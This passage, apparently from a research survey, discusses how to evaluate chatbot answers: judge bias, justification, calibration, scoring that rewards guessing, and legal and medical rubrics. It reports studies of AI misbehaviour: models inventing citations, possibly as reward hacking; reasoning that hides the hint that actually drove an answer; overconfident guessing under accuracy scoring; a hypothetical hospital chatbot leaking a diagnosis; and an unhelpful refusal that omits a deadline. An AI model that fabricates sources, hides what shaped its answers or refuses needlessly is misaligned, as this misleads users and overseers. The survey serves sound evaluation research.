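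The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors whichever model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can be badly wrong when this assumption fails. Suppose a second model is also right 73% of the time, but writes so persuasively that the judge passes 60% of its wrong answers. The judge would then pass about 85% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 83%, so two equally accurate models appear to be 10 points apart.

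Fiedler found such differences in practice, measuring a judge's quality as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics, the scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one of the two subjects, using a single set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model, and treating all estimates with caution when the judge's quality is low.

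A corrected score describes a batch of answers and does not show which ones the judge got wrong. In the first example, an answer the judge passed has an 86% chance of being right, and an answer it failed has an 18% chance of being right. A user who needs to rely on a particular answer has to look up its claims.

The method also assumes that the human marks are correct. If the people who marked the 200 answers had used an outdated key that gave the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres, a judge that accepted 330 would appear to have made a mistake, and the formula would correct for an error the judge never made.

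## Checking whether an answer is justified

A woman asks a chatbot whether the Park Street Pharmacy is open on Sundays. The chatbot finds the website of a pharmacy with the same name in another town, which opens on Sundays, and says yes. Her own pharmacy happens to open on Sundays too. The answer is true, but she would have got the same answer if her pharmacy had been closed. If she then asks about Christmas Eve, the chatbot may rely on the same website and give her a false answer.

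A judge who checks only the facts will accept this answer. *Justification* means the reasons, evidence or reliable process that entitle someone to a claim. The judge has to look for it separately, because checking the pharmacy's opening hours doesn't show how the chatbot arrived at them.

### Lucky truth

Many philosophers used to think that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and without knowing it he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and justified, but hardly anyone would say that he knew it.

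The pharmacy answer is similar, since a website with the right name is usually a good source for opening hours. A judge can check for this kind of luck by asking whether the answer would have changed if the fact had been different. Here it would not have. The answer is still true, but it gives the woman no reason to trust the chatbot about opening hours.

### Reasons and reliable processes

On one view, people are justified in believing something only if they have good reasons they could give if asked. Alvin Goldman proposed a rival view in 1979, *reliabilism*, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. For example, most people cannot remember where they learned that Paris is the capital of France. On Goldman's view, their belief is still justified, because memory is reliable for facts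 like this.

Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. It seems irrational for him to trust this belief. Someone using an unfamiliar chatbot that gives no reasons is in much the same position. A record showing that the chatbot's past answers on similar questions were usually right would give the user a reason to rely on it.

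The two views can disagree about answer D, "Canberra, because it is Australia's largest city". If justification depends on the reasons given, D fails, because its reason is false and would be a poor one even if it were true. If justification depends on the process, the judge needs to know how the model produced "Canberra". A model that nearly always names the right capital has a reliable process for naming capitals. Unless the model reasoned before answering, it also output "Canberra" before any of the explanation. A reliabilist could then count the city's name as justified and the explanation as a separate mistake.

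But the same model may be reliable at naming capitals and unreliable at explaining how cities became capitals, and D includes both a name and an explanation. Reliabilists have to say which process counts, a difficulty philosophers call the *generality problem*. In practice, the judge can mark the name and the reason separately. The name is enough for someone filling in a quiz, but someone who learns D's rule about largest cities will wrongly conclude that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.

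### Whether a cited document exists

Chatbots often cite documents as reasons for their answers. The quickest check is whether the document exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct citation. To confirm this, Naboulsi searched four databases and discarded any question about a supposed work whose title was close to that of a real one.

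The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations greatly increased the rate in the further-trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the fabrication.

These rates are probably too high. A language model with web search checked whether each document existed, but its searches became less reliable during the study, so it sometimes failed to find real works. The models being tested were also much weaker than the leading ones of 2026. Naboulsi cites earlier findings that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, so better models seem to invent fewer sources.

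It is not clear why models invent references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a base model's error rate on a type of fact should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This explains invented birthdays better than invented references, because most published works are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

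Naboulsi tested whether training might reward fake citations. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, not whether they were real, rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources. An evaluator who counted sources without checking them would therefore encourage fabrication. But Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Only an experiment that changed the reward during training could show that the reward was the cause.

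A judge who looks up a citation will often find that some details are wrong. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or misspelt name as an ordinary error if the citation still leads to the intended work, but as a fabrication if it leads to a different one.

### Whether the document supports the answer

An answer may cite a real document that does not support its claim. In 2025 Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering. They found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, including answers that cited a real case for something it did not establish. The only way to catch this mistake is to read the case.

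Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, graded support separately from correctness. They started with 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and gave four models ten passages to use in answering each question. In half the tests, they removed the passage containing the answer and all others on the same topic. A model judge then marked each attempted answer as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the passages, and checked its correctness against a reference answer.

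They put support above truth when ranking the answers. When the right passage was available, a fully supported answer ranked above a partly supported one, even if only the partly supported one was correct. When the passage was missing, declining to answer ranked above any attempt, including a correct answer from memory. This makes sense for a lawyer who has to show a court where a claim comes from. It makes less sense for a student who wants to know whether Victoria protects people from being tried twice for the same offence, because a model that reliably remembers that it does would be marked down for saying so.

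A model can answer from memory and attach a source afterwards, so a document that supports the answer may have played no part in producing it. To test this, the judge can change a detail in the document, such as a year, and ask again. If the answer changes to match, the model was relying on the document. If not, it was probably relying on something else. Removing the document is a weaker test, because the model might have used the document when it was there and its memory when it was not.

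Knowing whether the model used the document helps more with predicting whether its next answer will be justified than with judging this one. A juror may hear overwhelming evidence of guilt but vote to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face. The evidence justifies her verdict, but deciding that way could lead her to convict an innocent person in another trial.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

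Written reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right, as with Qwen3-32B's incorrect columns of digits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for such cases in answers to science questions. When a question is meant to test whether a model can derive the answer, the model may instead guess, try every possible answer, or start from a likely answer and check that it fits. According to Naboulsi's summary, the rate of such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on the easier tests to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts confirmed, so the real rates were probably higher.

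A shortcut can justify an answer. If an equation has only five possible solutions, trying all five proves which one is right. This is poor evidence that the model can do the algebra, but it is enough for a user who only wants the solution. A guess does not justify an answer, because the working gives the reader no reason to accept it.

Some developers ask the model to check its own reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this with ten models in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. In one test, they asked each model to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, then to judge in a new prompt whether the explanation was flawed. Average agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score could mean that the model failed to write a flawed explanation or that it failed to notice the flaw. In either case,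 its approval of its own reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

A high self-consistency score is not reassuring either. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, on medical cases where doctors had confirmed models' mistakes, the more self-consistent models repeated more of those mistakes. A model that misunderstands a disease can make the same error when it writes an answer and when it checks one.

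### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead contained plausible arguments about the subject of the question.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note attributing an answer to a Stanford professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

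These experiments show that written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer, but the reasons the model did write may still have had an effect. A person who takes a professor's word may also have thought about the question, and both may have led them toward the same answer.

A judge can assess a model's stated reasoning as an argument. A sound proof justifies its conclusion however the model found it. How the model actually reached its answer matters more when the reader cannot check the argument and has to trust it as an accurate account of what the model considered. For example, a company that uses a model to reject job applicants may want to know whether the applicants' ages affected the results. An explanation that mentions only their qualifications is poor evidence that age played no part.

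### What "likely" means

Answers often come with a degree of confidence instead of reasons. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 of them should be right, so a single wrong answer doesn't show bad calibration. Good calibration doesn't show knowledge either, because someone who answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin and always claims 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

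Training can weaken calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which show that the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a way of training a model to state its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is then

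$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The square of the part in brackets is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the truth. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns an average reward of 0.2, while stating 60% earns 0.36. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the model does best by stating $q=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. It cannot do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence, because that earns zero.

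Most chatbots express confidence in words, which readers may take to mean a higher or lower probability than the model's estimate. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) studies words such as "maybe" and "probably". A model may use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. A doctor who treats a disease only when it is at least 75% probable would then not treat one the model called "likely", even though the model's estimate was 80%.

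In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's probability estimates differed from people's for 12 of 17 expressions of uncertainty, but were statistically indistinguishable for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Kejriwal adds that changing "he" to "she" in the prompt, or switching the prompt from English to Chinese, could change a model's estimates.

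A model may use a word even more oddly in its own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o answered a set of science questions, "I think" went with a mean probability of 0.710 and "very likely" with only 0.355. GPT-4o is an old model, and some phrases may have been rare, but a user would be safer asking for a percentage. Even then, somebody has to compare the percentages with the share of answers that turn out to be right.

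### When it pays to guess

A well-calibrated model that is 60% sure of an answer could give it or say "I don't know". Which is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the cost in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with confidence $p$ can expect to score

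$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This expected score is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above the stated threshold. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should decline to answer.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
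|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Plain accuracy scoring gives no points for "I don't know", so it rewards guessing whenever a model has any chance of being right. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked every answer as either right or wrong. They argue that developers end up with models that guess because they choose models and training methods partly by these scores.

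The 2026 version of their paper includes an experiment in which a model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who judged the model by accuracy would have rejected the method. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point per mistake, the same method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

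Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. They declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. This is good evidence that the models were overconfident, but it does not show that accuracy scores caused this.

### What critics reply

Some researchers think no scoring rule can solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can always decline to answer. The two groups define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct one, presumably including "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods.

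The computer scientist Wei Xing objected in 2025 that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users would soon leave for a more confident rival. This may well be true, and if so, developers will probably keep rewarding guesses, but that doesn't make the guesses justified.

Some evidence also suggests that preference training discourages models from expressing doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a model trained to predict people's preferences gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. If other preference models behave the same way, changing the tests will not be enough.

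Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that behaves well when the instructions name a penalty may still guess when a parent asks about a child's rash. Their scheme also has no category for partial answers. A grader has to mark "Some time in the 1880s" as right, wrong or a refusal, even though it may be far more useful than "I don't know".

Some 2026 tests penalise mistakes. AA-Omniscience takes off one point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on this test in April 2026, but it answered wrongly instead of declining on 86% of the questions it didn't get right. That is about 37 wrong answers in every 100, for a net score of about 20. But most popular tests still use plain accuracy, and even AA-Omniscience sets a lower confidence threshold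 than a doctor or an engineer would want.

### Answering only from evidence

A stricter approach is to forbid any answer without a justification, however confident the model is. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that models hallucinate because nothing restricts their output to claims for which they have evidence. A model can have the same training text and prompt in two situations where different statements are true. It will then produce the same output in both, so nothing guarantees that the output is true. This does not show how often models will be wrong.

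Bouyamourn's remedy is *evidential closure*, which requires every output to have the same meaning as some claim in the evidence. On this account, two sentences have the same meaning if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. In practice, the model generates text freely and a second step discards everything that is not a paraphrase of the evidence. Bouyamourn calls a model *faithful* if it meets this requirement, and also *factual* if the evidence is correct. For example, a faithful model whose evidence is an old guidebook will still output the Eiffel Tower's outdated height of 324 metres.

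The rule forbids even simple deductions from the evidence. Suppose the evidence gives the populations of Sydney and Canberra. "Sydney has more people than Canberra" follows from the two figures, but it doesn't mean the same as either, so the rule forbids it. Elsewhere Bouyamourn asks only that the evidence *entail* the output, which would allow the comparison. That version still rules out conclusions that the evidence makes probable but not certain. A doctor who sees a typical rash and diagnoses measles has good evidence, but the rash does not entail measles. The model could report only the symptoms and, if its evidence included the figure, how often they indicate measles.

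### Certificates of entitlement

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a rule for what a machine may say in high-stakes matters such as health, law and politics. The system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a *certificate*, a record of the grounds that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". Jülich calls this the *Brouwerian assertibility constraint*, after the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only once somebody has a proof of it. Jülich adapts this idea to limit what the system may assert, but does not apply it to the truth of ordinary facts. He says the constraint is closer to the justification norm of assertion than to the knowledge norm.

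In Jülich's example, citizens ask a chatbot whether an energy minister took bribes for oil leases. The chatbot scores the public evidence from 0 to 1 and may make the accusation only if the score is at least 0.7. It also calculates a range for the score, which is 0.42 to 0.81 after the first press reports. Because part of this range is below 0.7, the chatbot returns "Undetermined" and names the kinds of evidence that could change the result. An ordinary system might use a single score of 0.73 and say that the minister is probably corrupt. When a congressional committee publishes documents and sworn testimony, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84, and the chatbot may assert the claim with the evidence attached. If the inquiry had cleared the minister and the range had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.29, the chatbot could have denied the claim.

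The certificate combines the two views of justification. It can include a measure of how reliable the system's calculation is, but it must also cite public grounds that people can examine. A model with an excellent record but no supporting documents would therefore not be allowed to make claims about the minister.

The table applies both proposals to four outputs. The evidence is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, Sydney has 5,638,830 people, and Canberra has 484,630. To compare the proposals, we assume that the question is important enough for Jülich's rule to apply.

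| Output | Same meaning as the evidence | Entailed by the evidence | Jülich's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Australia's capital is Canberra" | Allowed | Allowed | Asserted, with the source |
| "Sydney has more people than Canberra" | Forbidden | Allowed | Asserted, with both figures |
| "Canberra, because it is Australia's largest city" | Forbidden | Forbidden | City asserted, reason denied |
| "Canberra has a bakery" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Undetermined |

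The last output is certainly true, and any sensible person would accept it without a document. Jülich avoids most such cases by limiting the rule to high-stakes matters, but some high-stakes matters raise the same problem. For example, a man with crushing chest pain needs advice before anyone can diagnose him. The rule would forbid the chatbot to say whether he is having a heart attack, but the chatbot could still tell him to call an ambulance, with published emergency guidance as the certificate.

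Jülich warns that a company that writes the rules for certificates could make its system return "Undetermined" whenever an answer might cause trouble, by narrowing the questions the system covers or limiting the computing time for finding a certificate. He wants outsiders to audit these settings. The score also needs an audit, because a precise range around a badly designed score is not evidence of corruption.

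A certificate can't rule out luck either. If the committee's documents were forged but the minister had in fact taken bribes, the chatbot's certified accusation would be true only by accident, like Smith's belief about the coins. The certificate would still help, because anyone who discovered the forgery would know which answers to withdraw.

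## Judging answers by law, professional standards and ethics

A woman loses a federal court case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether she has 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does give 30 days in an ordinary civil case, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use this example in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* to argue that a real citation on the right topic is not enough. This mistake would only make her hurry, but if a chatbot told someone who had lost to a private company that she had 60 days, she could lose her right to appeal.

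The chatbot stated a rule correctly but applied it to the wrong case. A chatbot can also state and apply a rule correctly and then break it. Suppose a hospital's chatbot explains that it must not reveal a patient's diagnosis to her employer, then reveals it when the employer asks. Both statements are true, but making the second one breaks the rule.

An evaluator can check whether a chatbot has stated or applied a rule correctly by looking at the statute and the facts of the case, much as she would look up the height of the Eiffel Tower. Checking whether the output itself complies with a rule is different, because a true output may still break the rule. People can also ask whether a rule is a good one, which makes no sense for a height. Someone who thinks a 30-day limit is unfairly short can still correctly say that the limit is 30 days.

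### A figure that is right in one state and wrong in another

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its income limits are percentages of the federal poverty level and vary by state. The limit for infants in New York is 405%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly gave the same figure for New Mexico.

Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, defines correctness for questions like this. Let $G(q,j,t,d)$ be the value that a rule sets for a quantity $q$ in jurisdiction $j$ at time $t$ under definition $d$. An answer $A$ to a question about $(Q,J,T,D)$ is correct when

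$$A = G(Q,J,T,D)$$

The definition matters because the same Medicaid limit can appear as 205% or 200%, depending on whether the figure includes five percentage points of income that officials disregard.

Feng calls this a general theory, but it doesn't make truth relative. "New Mexico's limit for infants in July 2025 was 405%" is false wherever anyone says it. The place and date are part of the proposition, as they are for "Parliament sits in Melbourne", so a judge should add them to the claim before checking the figure. If the user hasn't named a state, the chatbot should ask which one.

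The data come from Feng's earlier paper, *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026). Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 153 questions about the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each model answered every question twice, without search tools and with little or no reasoning beforehand. The answer key came from an official data book, and a second source agreed with it on 101 of the 102 figures compared. The models were right in 48% to 68% of their answers about pregnancy and infants, but in only 21% and 28% of those about parents. Many of the wrong answers about parents were out of date, because some states set this limit in dollars and its value as a percentage changes every year.

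Among the other errors, an answer that matches another state's figure could also be an old figure from the right state. When asked about parents in Oklahoma, Claude answered 41%, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Feng therefore checked the wrong answers against more and more of each state's own records and counted how many still matched only other states' figures.

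| What the check ruled out first | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 47 |
| Some of the state's own earlier figures, its figures under the other definition, and federal figures | 16 | 32 |
| All of the state's own figures since 2018 as well | 10 | 25 |
| Every other number in the state's records as well | 8 | 15 |

Even the answers in the last row may not come from another state's rule. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong answer will often match another state's limit by chance. GPT's answer of 305% for pregnancy in Massachusetts matches the limit in both Missouri and West Virginia. Feng proves that no method can tell which of two matching rules a model used if it looks only at the question, the answer and the records. Either rule would have led to the same answer, so the method would have to give the same verdict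 in both cases.

A wrong limit can mislead an applicant whatever its source, but the source may matter to a developer because out-of-date figures and figures from the wrong state could need different remedies. The results may not apply to chatbots that search the web, but searching doesn't remove the problem. On state labour law, *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) reports that a search tool put the right provision among its top five results 93% of the time, while the model's own citations were right only 73% of the time.

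### Whether the law supports the advice

Taranukhin and Shwartz say that a legal claim has *warrant* if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current and has the legal status that the answer gives it. A dissenting judge's opinion may be real, relevant and accurately quoted, but an answer that presents it as the law has no warrant. A losing argument can have warrant if the answer presents it as an argument and mentions the authorities against it.

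They tried their scheme on 18 short answers they had written themselves, so the trial doesn't measure how often chatbots fail. It does show why refusing to answer isn't always safe. "Please consult a lawyer" contains no false claim, but it leaves out a deadline the woman could easily have learned. A better answer would include the deadline, which is 60 days because her opponent is a federal agency.

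### Marking legal reasoning issue by issue

A prediction that a court will dismiss a case can be right for bad reasons. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned 24,406 Korean district court judgments into trees of legal issues. In one case, a dead man's beneficiary sued an insurance company. The contract covered accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external, so the court had to decide whether something outside the man's body had killed him. The court dismissed the claim. A paramedic's report misled OpenAI's o3, which wrongly concluded that the man had choked.

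Each tree serves as a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Let $f$ be 1 if the model predicts the court's order correctly and 0 if not. If the case has $N$ issues below the main claim, and the answer mentions $c$ of them and decides $k$ of them as the court did, the score out of 10 is

$$S = 5f + \frac{2c + 3k}{N}$$

An answer that predicts the right order, mentions three of four issues and decides two of them correctly scores 8. An answer that predicts the right order without discussing any issue scores 5, and so does one that gets every issue right but draws the wrong conclusion. A client who only wants to know whether to sue might prefer the answer with the right order, while a lawyer preparing the case would learn much more from the one that gets the issues right.

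Two groups of lawyers marked 44 answers and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). When GPT and Gemini models acted as judges, their agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74. The models tended to be too generous because they accepted legal concepts that resembled the right ones. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models that took the test, with 5.71, though newer models would probably do better.

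The lawyers may have agreed so well partly because Lee and colleagues left out cases where the judge had discretion, such as choosing a sentence between six months and two years. The answer key also relies on court judgments, which can be wrong. If a higher court reverses a judgment, an answer that disagreed with the first court may turn out to have been right.

### Where the marking rules are silent

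Examiners for Thailand's bar examination give each essay up to 10 points, depending on whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is, but their marking rules don't cover every case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 essays. They all had the question, the official rules and a model answer.

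On ten of the essays, the examiners and the models largely agreed. They disagreed mainly on a question about when a company director's acts bind the company. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, not the section that decided the case, which makes an exception for outsiders who act in good faith. The marking rules don't cover answers that reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive section. Two examiners gave these essays 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, three gave scores between the two ranges, and one came close to the third examiner's scores but didn't match them consistently.

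Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing a model judge by how well it agrees with a human panel will favour the majority's reading. The warning is sensible, but three essays and three examiners are too few to show how common the strict reading is among Thai lawyers. The models' near-unanimity also does not prove that the generous mark is correct. The rules do not specify how many marks to deduct for the omission, so neither mark is wrong until the Bar Council decides.

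Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and the examiners did not know that any of the candidates were machines. These models averaged 13.1 out of 30, within the range of the 42 law students' scores but below the usual pass mark of 15. The models that scored lower on the exam agreed more with the majority when marking, so agreement with the majority was not a sign of greater legal skill.

### Reading the law and having authority

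In two American cases, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" ordinarily mean. Other writers have suggested that models could write whole judicial opinions. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for either task.

They call their first objection the *reliability gap*. Small changes to a prompt or a setting can change how a model interprets a text, sometimes enough to change who wins a case, so one answer to an improvised prompt is weak evidence. Their second objection, the *epistemic gap*, is that even a consistent method can measure the wrong thing. A model's predictions are good evidence of a word's ordinary meaning only if they match the judgements of the people who use the word, and supporters of the method haven't shown that they do.

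Both gaps affect legitimacy. People accept a judge's opinion largely because it shows how the judge worked from legal sources to a conclusion. A model can produce an equally persuasive opinion without doing that work, so the opinion's persuasiveness isn't evidence of the work. Grimmelmann and colleagues leave open the possibility that a machine could meet the standard, and they compare models with trademark surveys, which courts have come to accept.

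Researchers could narrow both gaps by testing models against surveys of ordinary speakers. But better results wouldn't by themselves give a model's readings legal force. A law student can read a contract correctly without binding anyone, while a judge's mistaken reading binds the parties until a higher court overturns it. Someone who only wants to predict what a court will decide may not need a reading with legal force.

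### How doctors' criteria become a score

A court's decision can often serve as the answer key for a legal question, but requests for medical advice seldom have one official answer. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) instead grades answers against criteria written by doctors. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build the test, which contains 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

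Suppose a parent asks what to give a six-year-old with a fever and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis. The doctors might award 10 points for telling the parent to take the child to emergency care, 5 for asking about a rash and 5 for giving a safe dose of paracetamol. They might deduct 8 for suggesting aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. An answer that does all four scores 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60%. An answer that only recommends emergency care scores 50%, although most doctors would presumably prefer it.

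Later tests have changed the scoring. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which covers Chinese medical practice, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to answers that meet too few of them. This stops a thin answer from getting credit for a few easy criteria, but it wouldn't stop the aspirin answer from winning. A veto would stop it, and Taranukhin and Shwartz propose one for law. Under their proposal, an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled gets no credit for how it handled the request.

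HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark adjusts scores for length because length can affect automated marking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in that product and 48.1 on its own, while answers by doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

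About a third of the cases came from doctors trying to find weaknesses in models, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations. A doctor may also lose marks for leaving out a point that a colleague would take for granted. The scores therefore don't show that the doctors were wrong more than half the time. OpenAI also built the test on which its own product came first. The comparison is good evidence that the model covered more of the points in the rubrics, but weaker evidence that patients would do better with its advice.

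### How far doctors agree

A rubric splits a judgement into smaller ones, but somebody still has to make them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that another judge has to decide what a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" means in each case.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians who marked the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at that rate without reading the answers would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a large margin.

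Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement, since the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain. Physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine has not settled, perhaps because they agree that the answer should mention the uncertainty.

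Adding the missing facts to every HealthBench conversation would make the marking more consistent, but the test would no longer measure whether a chatbot asks for facts that it needs. That is one of the skills that patients need most, and it was the theme on which physicians disagreed most (30.0%). The overall improvement in consistency would also be small, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the rest was carelessness or chance, since no physician marked the same case twice.

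### False answers and dangerous answers

A marker can ask what would happen if somebody followed the advice, instead of giving points for good features. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports an audit that took this approach. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional guidance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic, for a total of 49.6%.

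The experts also looked at completeness and at *false balance*, which treats scientific and unscientific claims as equals, so their result does not mean that half of the answers were false. "Some people treat cancer with chemotherapy and others use herbs" is true, but it could lead a patient to choose the herbs. A specialist could read the same sentence without risk, so whether an answer is problematic depends on who is likely to read it.

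A false answer can also be harmless. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none contained potentially harmful advice. A judge who records only accuracy or only harm will miss something the user needs to know.

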